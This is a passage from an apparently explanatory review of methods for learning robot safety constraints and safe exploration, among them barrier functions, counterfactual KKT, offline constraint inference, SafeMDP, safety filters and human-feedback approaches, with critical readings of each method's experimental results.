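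Plain GAIL's failures may have had little to do with obstacles. In an earlier test by Han and colleagues on the same type of car, GAIL repeatedly left the recorded path or drove in a circle. Its average distance from the path was 0.56 m, compared with 0.17 m for MPAIL.

The hardware test did not include AIRL, with or without a DBF. This omits the most informative comparison, because AIRL was the only method that avoided collisions in the maze without a DBF.

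No collisions in 20 trials is weak evidence of a low collision rate. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of 20 trials without a collision is (1 − p)²⁰. That probability is 5% when p = 0.139, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 14%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 trials without a collision.

The trials were probably not independent either, because each layout appeared five times. In the extreme case where a layout always produces the same outcome, there are only four independent results, and the upper limit rises to 53%.

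The evidence that a DBF reduces collisions is better. If the trials were independent and MPAIL were equally likely to collide with and without a DBF, all six of its collisions would occur without one only about 2% of the time. For GAIL's ten collisions, the figure is below 0.1%.

The demonstrations for this test came from a room without obstacles, so they never showed the expert giving up a shortcut or driving round anything. The learner could associate occupied cells with danger only because those cells appeared in its own data and never in the expert's. The same training could have taught the car to avoid any other feature missing from the expert's room. For example, if the simulator had marked patches of carpet and the expert's room had a bare floor, the car could have learned to avoid carpet.

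The car also relied on the motion-capture system to detect obstacles. The system supplied their positions 20 times a second, and the software used these to fill in the map. A robot with ordinary cameras would sometimes miss an obstacle, and the obstacle's occupancy value would then be 0.

### Was the learning itself safe?

Vishwakarma and colleagues also claim that a DBF makes online learning (learning by acting) safer. They measured safety by the cost rate, which fell steadily during training for all three algorithms when they used a DBF. GAIL with a DBF ended with the lowest rate, while MPAIL with a DBF had a slightly higher rate but earned far more reward. Without a DBF, MPAIL had a higher cost rate than with one, and GAIL failed to learn the task and kept breaking the constraint.

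Collisions can continue even as the cost rate falls. The tests that counted total collisions used MPAIL with a DBF, and the total per simulated environment kept growing throughout training. MPAIL trained in the maze for 300 rounds of 100 steps, so even an average cost rate of 1% would mean 300 steps in collision.

As in ICRL, the learner has to hit obstacles before it can learn to avoid them, and it does so while h is still largely untrained. A DBF can shorten this dangerous period but cannot remove it, and the algorithm does not stop actions that are about to cause a crash.

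AIRL is again an exception, as it had a lower cost rate during training and earned more reward without a DBF than with one. The researchers suggest that AIRL's reward is already cautious enough in this maze. They also note that the safety signal exists only in the discriminator and does not directly shape the policy's value function (its estimate of future reward), a limitation that could be relevant here. They propose training a separate safety value that accounts for where the robot could end up later.

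All of this learning took place in simulation. The real car ran only fully trained systems, so the hardware results are evidence about safety after training. The paper describes its results as a step towards safe online learning in the real world, which is fair if "safe" means fewer collisions than before.

### The choice of α

The designer also has to choose α. The researchers compared linear, cubic and exponential versions with MPAIL. The linear version reduced the cost rate fastest and accumulated the fewest collisions, while the exponential version reduced the cost rate most slowly.

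A steeper α lets a robot approach danger faster where h is positive, but requires a faster return to safety where h is negative. A robot that stays in a state with h = −0.2 receives D = −0.2 if α(h) = h, but only −0.008 if α(h) = h³, so the linear version gives it a much stronger incentive to leave.

The researchers explain the ranking similarly. The discriminator's outputs stayed between −0.5 and 0 in the training maze, and in that range their linear function was the steepest and their exponential one the flattest. This order depends on how they scaled the functions, since a plain exponential, e^h − 1, would be steeper than h³ over most of the range. So the result does not show that linear functions are better in general.

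Given this range of outputs, even the best moves in the maze barely satisfied the learned barrier condition, which requires D to be at least zero. Trained policies still avoided the walls, so D evidently ranked moves well enough to guide them, but zero did not reliably separate safe moves from unsafe ones. A safety filter that used zero as its threshold could reject almost every action.

### When the demonstrations are narrow

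Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that a DBF can become too cautious when the expert shows only a few of the valid ways to do a task. Suppose two equally safe corridors lead to a goal and the expert always takes the left one. Any states the learner visits in the right corridor are labelled unsafe, and no demonstration includes them as safe. Training then lowers h throughout that corridor, even if the learner never touches a wall there. If a crate later blocks the left corridor, the robot may stop in front of it although the right corridor is open.

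In the maze, the researchers reduced this problem by recording the expert in many wall layouts, which spread its routes over more of the floor. For other settings, they suggest collecting demonstrations where coverage is poor or making the barrier account for its uncertainty. A designer who knows some safety rules could also move the learner's harmless states into the safe data, so that a successful trip down the right corridor would be evidence that the corridor is safe. The researchers have not tested these three remedies.

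## Can constraints be learned without collecting unsafe data?

An algorithm can learn a constraint without unsafe exploration if it finds examples of forbidden behaviour in old recordings or generates them in a learned model of the dynamics. Using old recordings causes no new violations, but the violations they contain may have harmed someone. Simulated violations harm no one, but a model learned only from safe demonstrations may predict unsafe behaviour incorrectly.

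### Learning from a fixed dataset

*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) removes exploration from ICRL training. Its method, ICSDICE, is a form of offline ICRL, which infers the constraint from a fixed set of recordings.

ICSDICE applies the refused-shortcut argument to whole policies. It describes a policy by a distribution ρ, which gives how often the policy takes each action in each state. A distribution is "superior" if it earns more reward than the expert's. If the expert is optimal, every superior distribution must include a violation. The algorithm therefore looks for superior distributions and assigns a cost to something in them that the expert never did.

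Liu and colleagues explain that the search maximises

E_ρ[r] − β D(ρ ‖ ρ_O),

where E_ρ[r] is the average reward under ρ, ρ_O is the distribution of the recorded data, and D measures how far apart the two distributions are. The weight β keeps the search close to behaviour that the data cover. This means that the data must include more than the expert's trips. If every recorded trip takes the detour, the algorithm has nothing from which to construct the shortcut.

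ICSDICE therefore needs a second dataset from other policies, which may break the constraint. Its benchmark has five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, each with about 50,000 steps from an expert and 200,000 from other policies. Figures in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, by Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), imply that between 23% and 74% of the steps from other policies break the true constraint, depending on the task. That is at least 45,000 violations per task. These simulated violations harmed nobody, but with real cars the danger would just move from training to data collection.

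Other offline methods also rely on bad examples. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) does not need a reward or safety cost for each step, but its algorithm learns what to avoid from recordings of undesirable behaviour.

Using old records is easier to justify when the events would have happened anyway, as in medicine. In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) studied sepsis treatment with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Physicians gave doses above 0.75 μg/kg/min, a level associated with higher mortality, in 2.27% of cases. A policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning recommended such doses in 7.44% of cases. It also recommended sudden dose changes of more than 0.75 in 21% of cases, compared with 2.45% for physicians.

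Fang and colleagues trained a model on the records and used it to generate courses of treatment that might break the unknown constraint. Their algorithm inferred the constraint by comparing these with the physicians' decisions. A policy trained under the constraint recommended none of the excessive doses or sudden changes, but no patient received its recommendations. Avoiding such treatment entirely is also not necessarily ideal, because some patients may have needed a high dose.

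### What an optimal demonstration reveals

Zhang and colleagues go further by learning the constraint from safe demonstrations alone. They assume the reward is known and learn the dynamics from the expert's recordings. They write the constraint as c(s, a) ≤ 0, so positive values are forbidden, which is the opposite of the sign convention for a barrier function h.

Their method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which the best allowed solution of a constrained problem normally satisfies. Suppose a robot's reward is its position x, so that it gains by moving right, but it stops at x = 2. The reward is still rising there, so something must be holding the robot back. If the constraint is c(x) = x − 2 ≤ 0, the conditions are:

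- The solution obeys the constraint, so c ≤ 0.
- A number λ ≥ 0, called a multiplier, measures how strongly the constraint holds the solution back.
- The constraint has an effect only where the solution touches it, so λc = 0.
- The slope of the reward equals λ times the slope of c, so no small allowed change would help.

Both slopes are 1 here, so λ = 1 satisfies all four conditions. If the reward were −(x − 2)², its slope at x = 2 would be zero and λ would be zero too. The robot would have stopped there even without a constraint, so we could learn nothing about a constraint from its behaviour.

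A trajectory has a multiplier λ for each step, plus multipliers for the dynamics, because changing one state also changes the later ones. To learn a constraint, the algorithm takes the demonstration as given and searches for a c that makes the conditions hold.

### When only one number is unknown

If the designer knows the form of the constraint, the algorithm can search directly for the missing number and the multipliers. Zhang and colleagues tested this on four simulated systems, using one demonstration for each. On two of the systems, they also gave ICSDICE the same form of constraint, along with the extra data it uses.

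| System | Unknown number | True value | KKT estimate | ICSDICE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Squared radius of an obstacle | 64 | 64 | – |
| Swimmer | Squared radius of an obstacle | 0.04 | 0.0484 | – |
| HalfCheetah | Lowest allowed position | −3.0 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| BlockedAnt | Lowest allowed position | −3.0 | −2.05 | −3.99 |

The Swimmer's estimate corresponds to a radius of 0.22 instead of 0.2. The obstacle's centre was known for both the Swimmer and the Quadcopter, so only its size had to be estimated.

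On BlockedAnt, the KKT estimate forbids a safe strip 0.95 wide. The researchers link this error to the demonstration, which satisfied the KKT conditions less well than the other demonstrations did. ICSDICE's error was about the same size but more dangerous, because it allowed a forbidden strip 0.99 wide.

The paper also proves that, under certain smoothness conditions, a small error in the dynamics model causes at most a roughly proportional error in the estimate. The result does not cover large errors, and the size of the effect depends on the problem.

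### Generating the missing violations

When the form of the constraint is unknown, Zhang and colleagues represent c by a neural network. The KKT conditions then provide too little information, because the algorithm can check them only at states the expert visited. Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT) adds counterfactual trajectories, which show what the expert could have done and did not do. It works as follows:

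1. Train a neural network to predict the next state from the expert's recorded states and actions.
2. Take a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration and create 64 altered versions by adding random noise to the expert's actions.
3. Use the model to predict where each altered version and the original would lead from the same starting state.
4. Score each prediction by its reward over the 24 steps plus an estimate of the reward still to come.
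5. Keep the altered trajectories that score higher than the original.
6. Train c to be positive on average along the trajectories it kept, and to satisfy a simplified form of the KKT conditions on the expert's data.

The algorithm includes an estimate of future reward so that it doesn't label a sequence of steps a violation just for earning reward sooner. Suppose the expert's 24 steps earn 10 and leave the robot where it can expect another 50, for a total of 60. An altered version earns 12 but ends where the robot can expect only 40, so its total is 52 and the algorithm discards it. Another earns 12 and ends where the robot can expect 52. Its total of 64 is higher than the expert's, so the algorithm treats it as a violation.

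Training on whole trajectories was numerically unstable. The training loss became infinite or undefined on two tasks, and the reward collapsed on the others. CF-KKT therefore simplifies the KKT conditions by treating each step separately and calculating λ from c instead of solving for it.

### Why a better trajectory must break the constraint

The paper's Lemma 1 justifies step 5 under ideal conditions. Let J be the reward over the altered steps plus the highest reward any allowed continuation could earn afterwards, or minus infinity if no allowed continuation exists. Under the lemma, if J is higher for the altered actions than for the expert's, the altered actions must break the constraint somewhere.

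To prove this, suppose the altered actions earn a higher J without breaking the constraint. J is then not minus infinity, so an allowed continuation exists. The altered actions followed by the best continuation form an allowed trajectory that earns more than the expert did from the same state. This contradicts the fact that the expert's trajectory is the best overall, which means its remaining part must also be the best from that state.

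The lemma makes three assumptions, and each can fail:

- **The expert is globally optimal.** If the expert overlooked a safe shortcut, the algorithm will forbid it.
- **The dynamics model is exact.** If the model exaggerates the robot's speed, a harmless trajectory may appear to beat the expert, and the algorithm will forbid it. If it underestimates the speed, the algorithm may discard a real violation.
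- **The value of the continuation is exact.** An estimate that is too high makes harmless trajectories look forbidden, and one that is too low hides violations.

The last assumption is especially hard to meet near danger. For example, an altered trajectory might end with a car heading for a wall too fast to stop. No allowed continuation exists, so the exact value of that state is minus infinity. CF-KKT learns its estimate only from states the expert visited, and it may give this state a high value because the car has travelled so far. The algorithm would then forbid the whole stretch, including early states from which the car could still have braked in time.

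Even with all three assumptions, the lemma guarantees only that each trajectory contains at least one violation, whereas CF-KKT raises the average of c over all 24 steps. That average includes the starting state, which the expert visited safely. The training terms for the expert's data have to correct errors such as raising c at this safe state.

### Results in four mazes

The maze tests used a simulated point robot with momentum and about 30,000 steps of safe demonstrations per maze. ICSDICE received another 7,000 steps that could contain violations.

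Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing the area that is both unsafe and predicted to be unsafe by the area that is either. The score averaged 0.707 for CF-KKT and 0.425 for ICSDICE. If the predicted and true unsafe regions were the same size, they would share about 83% of their area for CF-KKT and 60% for ICSDICE.

This measure counts each method's highest-scoring 15% of positions as unsafe, so it tests whether c ranks positions correctly but not whether c crosses zero in the right place. The researchers also set the robot's speed to zero at every position, so the test does not show whether the constraint leaves the robot enough distance to stop.

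They then gave each learned map to a route planner and counted the share of time steps that the robot spent in the unsafe region:

| Maze | Planner with the true map (%) | ICSDICE (%) | CF-KKT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8 | 17.4 | 4.2 |
| Wide | 3.2 | 20.0 | 8.5 |
| Disk | 0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| Zigzag | 6.0 | 20.9 | 9.3 |

The planner with the true map had violations because the robot sometimes cut corners while following its route. Much of CF-KKT's 9.3% on the Zigzag maze may therefore come from the controller rather than the learned map.

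### Results on five simulated robots

On all five tasks in the MuJoCo benchmark, policies trained under CF-KKT's constraint had fewer violations than those trained under ICSDICE's. The table gives average violations per 1,000 steps over ten training runs.

| Task | Rule | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Limit on forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 96.8% |
| BlockedAnt | Limit on joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 81.4% |
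| BlockedHopper | Limit on the foot joint's angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 84.1% |
| HalfCheetah | Limit on backward position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 34.6% |
| Walker | Limit on forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 56.3% |

The HalfCheetah result could be due to chance. The standard deviation across runs was 59 for ICSDICE and 49 for CF-KKT, so the difference of 29 is only about 1.2 times its standard error. On Walker, the imitation method SMODICE had fewer violations than CF-KKT but earned much less reward.

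Training these policies used unsafe data. After CF-KKT learned the constraint from safe demonstrations, the researchers trained each policy partly on the benchmark's 200,000 other steps, leaving out those that the learned constraint classified as unsafe. They did this to match the procedure for ICSDICE. The maze results are better evidence for learning without unsafe data, because the planner needed only the learned map.

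The researchers also used the true rules to check the trajectories that CF-KKT kept. On every task, at least 92% of these trajectories contained a violation, and 75% to 100% of individual states broke a rule. On HalfCheetah, no trajectory was past the position limit after one step, but 83% were past it at the last step.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the check applied the true rules to states that the model had predicted. It did not test whether the altered actions would have led to those states. The paper also does not report the violation rate among the trajectories that CF-KKT discarded. If nearly all altered trajectories broke the rules, choosing the ones with higher reward would add little. Even if every chosen trajectory did break the rules, together they could still miss much of the forbidden region.

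The reward also made some tasks easier. In Ant and Walker, moving faster brings more reward, so trajectories that beat the expert tend to break a speed limit. If breaking a rule brings no extra reward, CF-KKT does not favour trajectories that violate it.

### How good were the learned constraints?

Because a policy can violate even a correct constraint, Zhang and colleagues also tested the constraints directly on steps from the benchmark's other policies. Their ranking score is the probability that c is higher for a randomly chosen unsafe state than for a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

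| Task | Steps truly safe (%) | Steps CF-KKT allowed (%) | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 77 | 68 | 0.83 |
| BlockedAnt | 63 | 53 | 0.62 |
| BlockedHopper | 45 | 24 | 0.60 |
| HalfCheetah | 51 | 36 | 0.99 |
| Walker | 26 | 20 | 0.71 |

On HalfCheetah, the learned constraint ranked states almost perfectly and was too strict overall, yet the policy still broke the rule on 54 of every 1,000 steps. Most of those violations probably happened because the policy did not stay within the learned constraint. On BlockedAnt, the policy had few violations even though the learned constraint ranked states only slightly better than guessing.

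CF-KKT needs both the counterfactual trajectories and the KKT conditions. With counterfactual trajectories alone, the average ranking score was 0.78, but the constraint forbade every step in the test, and some of the resulting policies had no violations because they barely moved. With the KKT conditions alone, the average score was 0.56, and the constraint was too permissive on four of the five tasks. The expert's data mainly help place the boundary, while the counterfactuals help distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

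### When the reward is also learned

CF-KKT requires both the reward and its slope, because the KKT conditions compare slopes. A network can predict rewards accurately and still get the slopes wrong. For example, a curve with small ripples can stay close to a straight line while its slope keeps changing sign.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the true reward with a neural network. When they trained the network only to predict reward values, violations rose to 133.5 per 1,000 steps on HalfCheetah and 89.4 on BlockedAnt, both worse than ICSDICE's. When they also trained it to match the true reward's slopes, violations fell to 51.1 and 67.0. But a designer who can supply those slopes already knows the reward up to a constant, so this does not solve the problem of an unknown reward.

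### Using a model away from its training data

CF-KKT avoids unsafe exploration by using a model to evaluate actions the expert did not take, but that model was trained only on the expert's own actions. The changes made to the expert's actions can also be large. In the MuJoCo tests, actions ranged from −1 to 1 and the added noise had a standard deviation of 2, so an expert action of 0 would be moved to one of the two limits about 62% of the time. A careful expert may seldom have taken such extreme actions.

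Errors can also accumulate, since each prediction is the starting point for the next. If the model misplaces the robot by 1 cm per step in the same direction, the error reaches 24 cm after 24 steps. Longer stretches allow slow violations to appear, but they also allow errors to grow. Stretches of 24 steps led to fewer violations than stretches of 12 or 48 on all five tasks, although results varied a lot between runs.

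The tests did not require the learned model to predict the effects of collisions, which is one of the hardest problems for such a model. The maze obstacles did not physically block the robot, and the MuJoCo tasks added rules to standard simulated robots without changing how they moved. The model could therefore apply what it had learned on the safe side of the boundary to the unsafe side. A real collision changes the motion abruptly, and safe demonstrations contain no examples of that.

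Such a model can fail badly in driving. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested world models, which are learned models that predict future scenes, in this case as video. Each model received an image from half a second before a real collision and the path the car then took. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, predicted a collision in only 9 and 12 of 100 cases, respectively. In the other cases, their videos showed, for example, the car leaving its given path or the other vehicle vanishing.

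This kind of optimism affects CF-KKT differently from a planner that uses the model to choose actions. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can drive through a wall, a planner may send the robot there. CF-KKT could benefit from the error by learning to forbid that route, because it would have a higher reward than the expert's detour. But if the model instead predicts a path around the wall, CF-KKT may find no violation or may forbid that harmless path. Zhang and colleagues did not test CF-KKT with camera images, where such errors are well documented.

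Models of robot arms make similar mistakes. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) altered successful demonstrations and executed the new actions to confirm that they failed. A model trained on the standard data predicted success for 80% of these failures. Training on such failures reduced the rate to 38% on average. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a model that generated a video of a robot successfully lifting a milk carton, although the prompt specified that the lift would fail.

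Some evidence suggests that models can predict failures without examples of failure from the task. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) reports that a world model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations generated realistic failures, such as a robot arm stopping short of its target. The paper gives only examples and does not show how often the model predicted failures correctly. Stopping short is also much closer to normal behaviour than crashing is.

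Zhang and colleagues suggest accounting for the model's uncertainty, which could stop CF-KKT from relying on its least reliable predictions but would also leave it with less evidence about unfamiliar states. Most other proposed remedies add examples of failure, so they need a way to get those examples without causing harm.

One answer is to collect unsafe data, such as crashes, in a simulator. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) combined recordings of real driving with 88,000 simulated clips, some from a car that chose its steering and speed at random. The simulated clips also reduced the model's error in following an expert's path on real roads, from 1.18 to 0.86.

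Recordings of past accidents are another source, since using them requires no new crashes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* trained a new model on ordinary driving and about 6,200 clips of real crashes. The model predicted 86% of the imminent collisions. On ordinary clips from the same collection, it wrongly predicted a collision 8% of the time, compared with 2% for the existing models.

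They also tested it on recordings from a van that a human drove towards a pedestrian dummy. At each decision point, each model's predictions determined whether to brake or drive on. Once the dummy had started to cross, Vista's predictions led to braking at 30% of the decision points, while the new model's predictions led to braking at all of them. Before the dummy moved, the new model's predictions led to unnecessary braking at 10% of the decision points.

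## What must be known in advance for exploration to be safe?

Suppose two buildings are identical except for one patch of floor that the expert never crossed. The patch is solid in one building and a thin panel over a lift shaft in the other, and the robot's sensors cannot detect the difference. The patch is not on any shortcut, so the expert drives the same way in both buildings and the demonstrations are identical.

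Until the robot reaches the patch, everything it observes is the same in both buildings too. A learning algorithm therefore makes the same choices in both, or makes them with the same probabilities if it uses randomness. If it drives onto the patch 30% of the time in the solid building, it falls down the shaft 30% of the time in the other. An algorithm that never falls must never cross the patch in either building, even though crossing is harmless in one.

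To be safe from its first step, a learner must therefore either always avoid such states or know something in advance that distinguishes the two buildings. Avoiding them also takes some knowledge, because a robot that does not know how well it brakes may slide onto the patch while trying to stay off it. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) likewise say in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* that safe exploration is impossible without any prior knowledge of the safety measure, for example when safety can change abruptly from one state to the next.

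### Expanding a known safe region

The SafeMDP algorithm starts from a few states known to be safe and adds others step by step. It assumes that the result of each action is known exactly and that safety depends on a quantity r(s), which must stay above a known limit r_min. The values of r are not known in advance, but the robot can take noisy measurements of them. The crucial assumption is that r changes smoothly, with a known Lipschitz constant L.

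The algorithm models r with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an estimate μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) for every state, including those without measurements. From these it calculates a cautious lower limit, l(s) = μ(s) − √β σ(s), where β sets the degree of caution. A new state s′ counts as safe if some state s in the current safe set satisfies

l(s) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ r_min.

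Suppose r_min = 0 and r can change by at most 0.5 per metre. If the lower limit where the robot stands is 0.8, everything within 1.6 m is safe. The robot drives 1.5 m, measures again and finds a lower limit of 0.2. This measurement guarantees safety only within 0.4 m of its new position, so the robot's steps become shorter as it approaches danger.

The robot also needs a safe path to each new state and a safe path back, since a rover might roll gently into a crater it cannot climb out of. Among the states that pass these checks, the algorithm picks those where a favourable measurement would enlarge the safe set. It sends the robot to the most uncertain of them, updates the model and repeats.

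Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the robot never enters an unsafe state. After a finite number of measurements, it also identifies every state it could safely have reached, up to a set accuracy. It does not explore safe states that it could reach only by passing through unsafe ones.

Assuming that safety changes smoothly between nearby states resolves the puzzle of the two buildings. It rules out the lift shaft, because safety would have to drop sharply within a few centimetres at the edge. If the shaft is there anyway, the guarantee does not apply. The assumption therefore suits places where safety changes gradually, such as hillsides, better than floors with holes in them.

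The researchers tested SafeMDP on a simulated rover, using height maps of a 120 m by 70 m area of Mars. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, but the algorithm used a limit of 25°. It explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without attempting an unsafe move. A version that ignored the return path soon got stuck, and one that ignored the slope limit attempted an unsafe move at the edge of a crater.

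The theorem does not cover this experiment, because the researchers fixed β at 2 and tuned the smoothness settings to the terrain. The theorem's formula for β contains a factor of 300 and grows with the number of measurements. With β = 2, the lower limit is only 1.4 standard deviations below the estimate, so under the model the true value would fall below this limit about 8% of the time. The researchers explain that guaranteeing safety over many steps at once makes exploration very conservative.

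### Filtering actions during training

A designer who already has a barrier function can use it as a safety filter from the first step of training, to restrict the actions of even a random policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the use of such filters during both training and deployment.

The method of Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, needs a valid barrier h and a rough model of the dynamics. A Gaussian process learns the model's errors from the robot's own movements, and the filter allows for what is still uncertain:

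predicted h(s′) − margin for uncertainty ≥ (1 − η)h(s) − ξ.

η is the slope of α in the barrier condition. The slack ξ is nonzero only when no available action can meet the condition. If h(s) = 1 and η = 0.5, the next value of h must be at least 0.5. With an uncertainty margin of 0.2, the filter requires a prediction of at least 0.7. When more data reduce the margin to 0.05, a prediction of 0.55 is enough.

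If the filter never needs slack, the system stays in the safe set with a probability chosen by the designer. If the slack never exceeds 0.05, the system may leave the set, but h falls no lower than −0.05/0.5, or −0.1.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within one radian of upright. They gave the method a model that overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. The pendulum never left the safe range during training, while two standard algorithms without a filter left it by a wide margin. In a second test, a simulated car had to stay at least 2 m from the cars in front and behind. The car always kept this distance with the filter, but almost every trial without the filter included a collision, even late in training.

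Emam and colleagues extended this approach to a wider class of barriers, including ones for round obstacles, and also had no violations in simulated training. Both methods need the barrier to be correct, including at the lift shaft. Cheng and colleagues note that having a valid safe set is a significant assumption and that computing one is difficult.

### Can the filter come off after training?

A policy that trains behind a filter may come to depend on it. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CBF-RL* with a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. Their method combines a filter with a penalty that reduces the reward whenever the filter corrects the policy. The table shows how often each policy succeeded in 1,000 random test environments.

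| Used during training | Success with a filter in the test (%) | Success without one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0 | 92.7 |
| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9 |
| Neither | – | 51.4 |

Without its filter, the filter-only policy did worse than one trained with no protection. The filter had corrected the policy's dangerous actions during training, so nothing had discouraged the policy from proposing them.

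The penalty alone produced almost as good a final policy as the combination. The filter mainly prevented violations during training, although it also helped when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion. With these disturbances and no runtime filter, the success rate was 91.7% for the combination and 87.6% for the penalty alone.

The researchers also used the combined method to train a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in 4,096 parallel simulations. The real robot then ran without a filter. It walked around obstacles even when its commands would have led to a collision, and it climbed stairs with 30 cm risers, where a policy trained without the method stumbled. The paper describes individual runs and gives no failure rate.

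This is good evidence that safe behaviour can carry over from simulation to a complicated machine, but the robot did not explore in the real world. The designers also wrote the barriers by hand. The barrier for obstacles was the distance to the nearest one, and the barrier for stairs was the distance between the toe and the next riser. The researchers leave finding barriers automatically to future work.

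### Showing the robot what is nearly dangerous

People can supply the missing unsafe examples without causing harm by showing the robot states that are close to failure. In *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function*, Yang, Chen and Gombolay (2022) proposed collecting states that the robot must pass through before it can fail. If h is negative in all of these states and the robot always obeys the barrier condition, it cannot reach the failure set behind them. These states form a layer like the artificial unsafe points that Robey and colleagues put around the demonstrations, except that this layer surrounds the failure set.

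In that paper's experiments, a program collected the unsafe examples, which were 1,024 states in which the robot was within a set distance of an obstacle. The designers therefore already knew the rule that the barrier had to learn. The barrier acted only as a penalty on the policy, and collisions fell by 16% to 49% across three simulated tasks. The penalty applied only after an imitation algorithm had trained the policy to convergence, so the barrier did not protect early exploration.

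SECURE, a later method from the same group, replaced the penalty with a shield (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*). At each step, the shield samples actions from the policy and keeps those that satisfy the barrier condition. If too few do, it samples more widely. It then averages the safe actions so that the robot still pursues its task. If the average is unsafe, it uses the safe action closest to that average.

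The source of the unsafe examples differed between tasks. The table compares SECURE with AIRL, which had no shield.

| Task | Source of the unsafe examples | Dangerous runs with AIRL (%) | Dangerous runs with SECURE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car among 16 moving cars | A distance threshold in a program | 75.4 | 4.2 |
| Simulated arm pushing a tall block | Simulated pushes that knocked the block over | 31.3 | 0 |
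| Real arm cutting food beside a person | Researchers' arms held close to the robot | 100 | 0 |

The last row covers only ten runs per method. A method with no dangerous runs in ten could still have a true rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. All these rates are for finished systems and exclude violations during training.

In one study, 12 ordinary users provided the examples for a robot that served coffee while they reached for a book. Each participant moved an arm around the stationary robot and tilted the cup to show what felt safe and unsafe. Ratings were highest when the robot learned the task from everyone's demonstrations and the barrier from that participant's own examples, but the differences were not statistically significant. When the robot learned the barrier from everyone's examples, one participant felt that it was aiming the cup at their face, while another found it far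 too cautious.

The robot stands still while users give these examples, so the examples cannot show that a position is safe at low speed but dangerous at high speed. They also have to cover every side of the danger. If a user shows only what is too close on the left, the network has to extrapolate what is too close on the right. Unsafe examples are harder to collect than safe ones, but the researchers found that the barrier became too permissive when safe examples outnumbered unsafe ones by more than two to one in the car task, or four to one in the pushing task.

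Yang and colleagues accept that the approach may not work for driving, where demonstrating undesirable states could endanger people. SECURE also needs a model of the dynamics to predict where each action leads.

### Asking people about imagined behaviour

A person can also judge dangerous behaviour without the robot carrying it out. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) developed ReQueST in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. The method generates trajectories in a learned model, and a user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A reward model learns from these labels before the robot acts.

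Random trajectories would waste the user's time, so the algorithm searches for four kinds of informative example:

- trajectories on which several copies of the reward model disagree
- trajectories with the highest predicted reward, which can reveal bad behaviour that the model wrongly rewards
- trajectories with the lowest predicted reward, which add examples of danger
- trajectories unlike any the user has already labelled

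The method also favours trajectories that are probable under the learned model, because users cannot judge trajectories they don't understand. In a simple navigation task with simulated users, the reward model classified every unsafe state correctly and the robot never entered one. Methods without such queries detected no unsafe states, and their robots failed 75% of the time.

The dynamics model came from random exploration, which would be dangerous on a real robot. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced that exploration with human control. Twenty people spent a total of 160 hours exploring a simulated 3D world while trying to avoid danger. A network trained on their recordings learned to predict video of what would happen next. Two other people then spent a total of ten hours watching clips generated by the network and drawing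 a curve to show how good or bad each moment was.

The agent had to collect apples without falling off the edge of a platform. ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, including falls during data collection. Mistakes by the people who explored the world caused most of the remaining falls. The agent collected two of the three apples on average.

Removing every recording that contained a fall made no significant difference to the finished agent's safety. This is probably because people marked the area near the edge as bad, so the model had to predict only the approach to the edge, not the fall itself. In Counterfactual KKT, by contrast, no person checks the model's predictions for danger.

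Human judgement helps only if the imagined scene shows the danger. A model trained on recordings of solid floor would show solid floor over the lift shaft too, and a viewer would approve the route. The contractors also had to explore widely for the model to cover the whole environment, but ordinary expert demonstrations may cover only a few routes.

### Learning a constraint from comparisons

Comparing two trajectories is often easier than scoring every moment of one. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, use comparisons together with a label that marks each trajectory as safe or unsafe. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers trajectory 1 is

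P = 1 / (1 + e^(C₁ − C₂)),

where C₁ and C₂ are the learned total costs of the two trajectories. If C₁ is lower than C₂ by 2, the probability is 88%.

The researchers mainly object that this model learns the order of the costs but not their size. Suppose nine trips each have a true cost of 10, and a tenth has a cost of 200 because one collision led to several more. The average is 29, above a limit of 20. If the model gives the tenth trip a cost of 40 and the others their true cost, it ranks all ten correctly, but the average is only 13, so a policy that breaks the limit would pass.

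The proposed remedy is a "dead zone" above the cost limit. The standard method trains the cost function to place unsafe trajectories just above the limit, while the proposed method trains it to place them above the limit by an extra amount δ. The table shows the true average cost per run for three simulated robot tasks.

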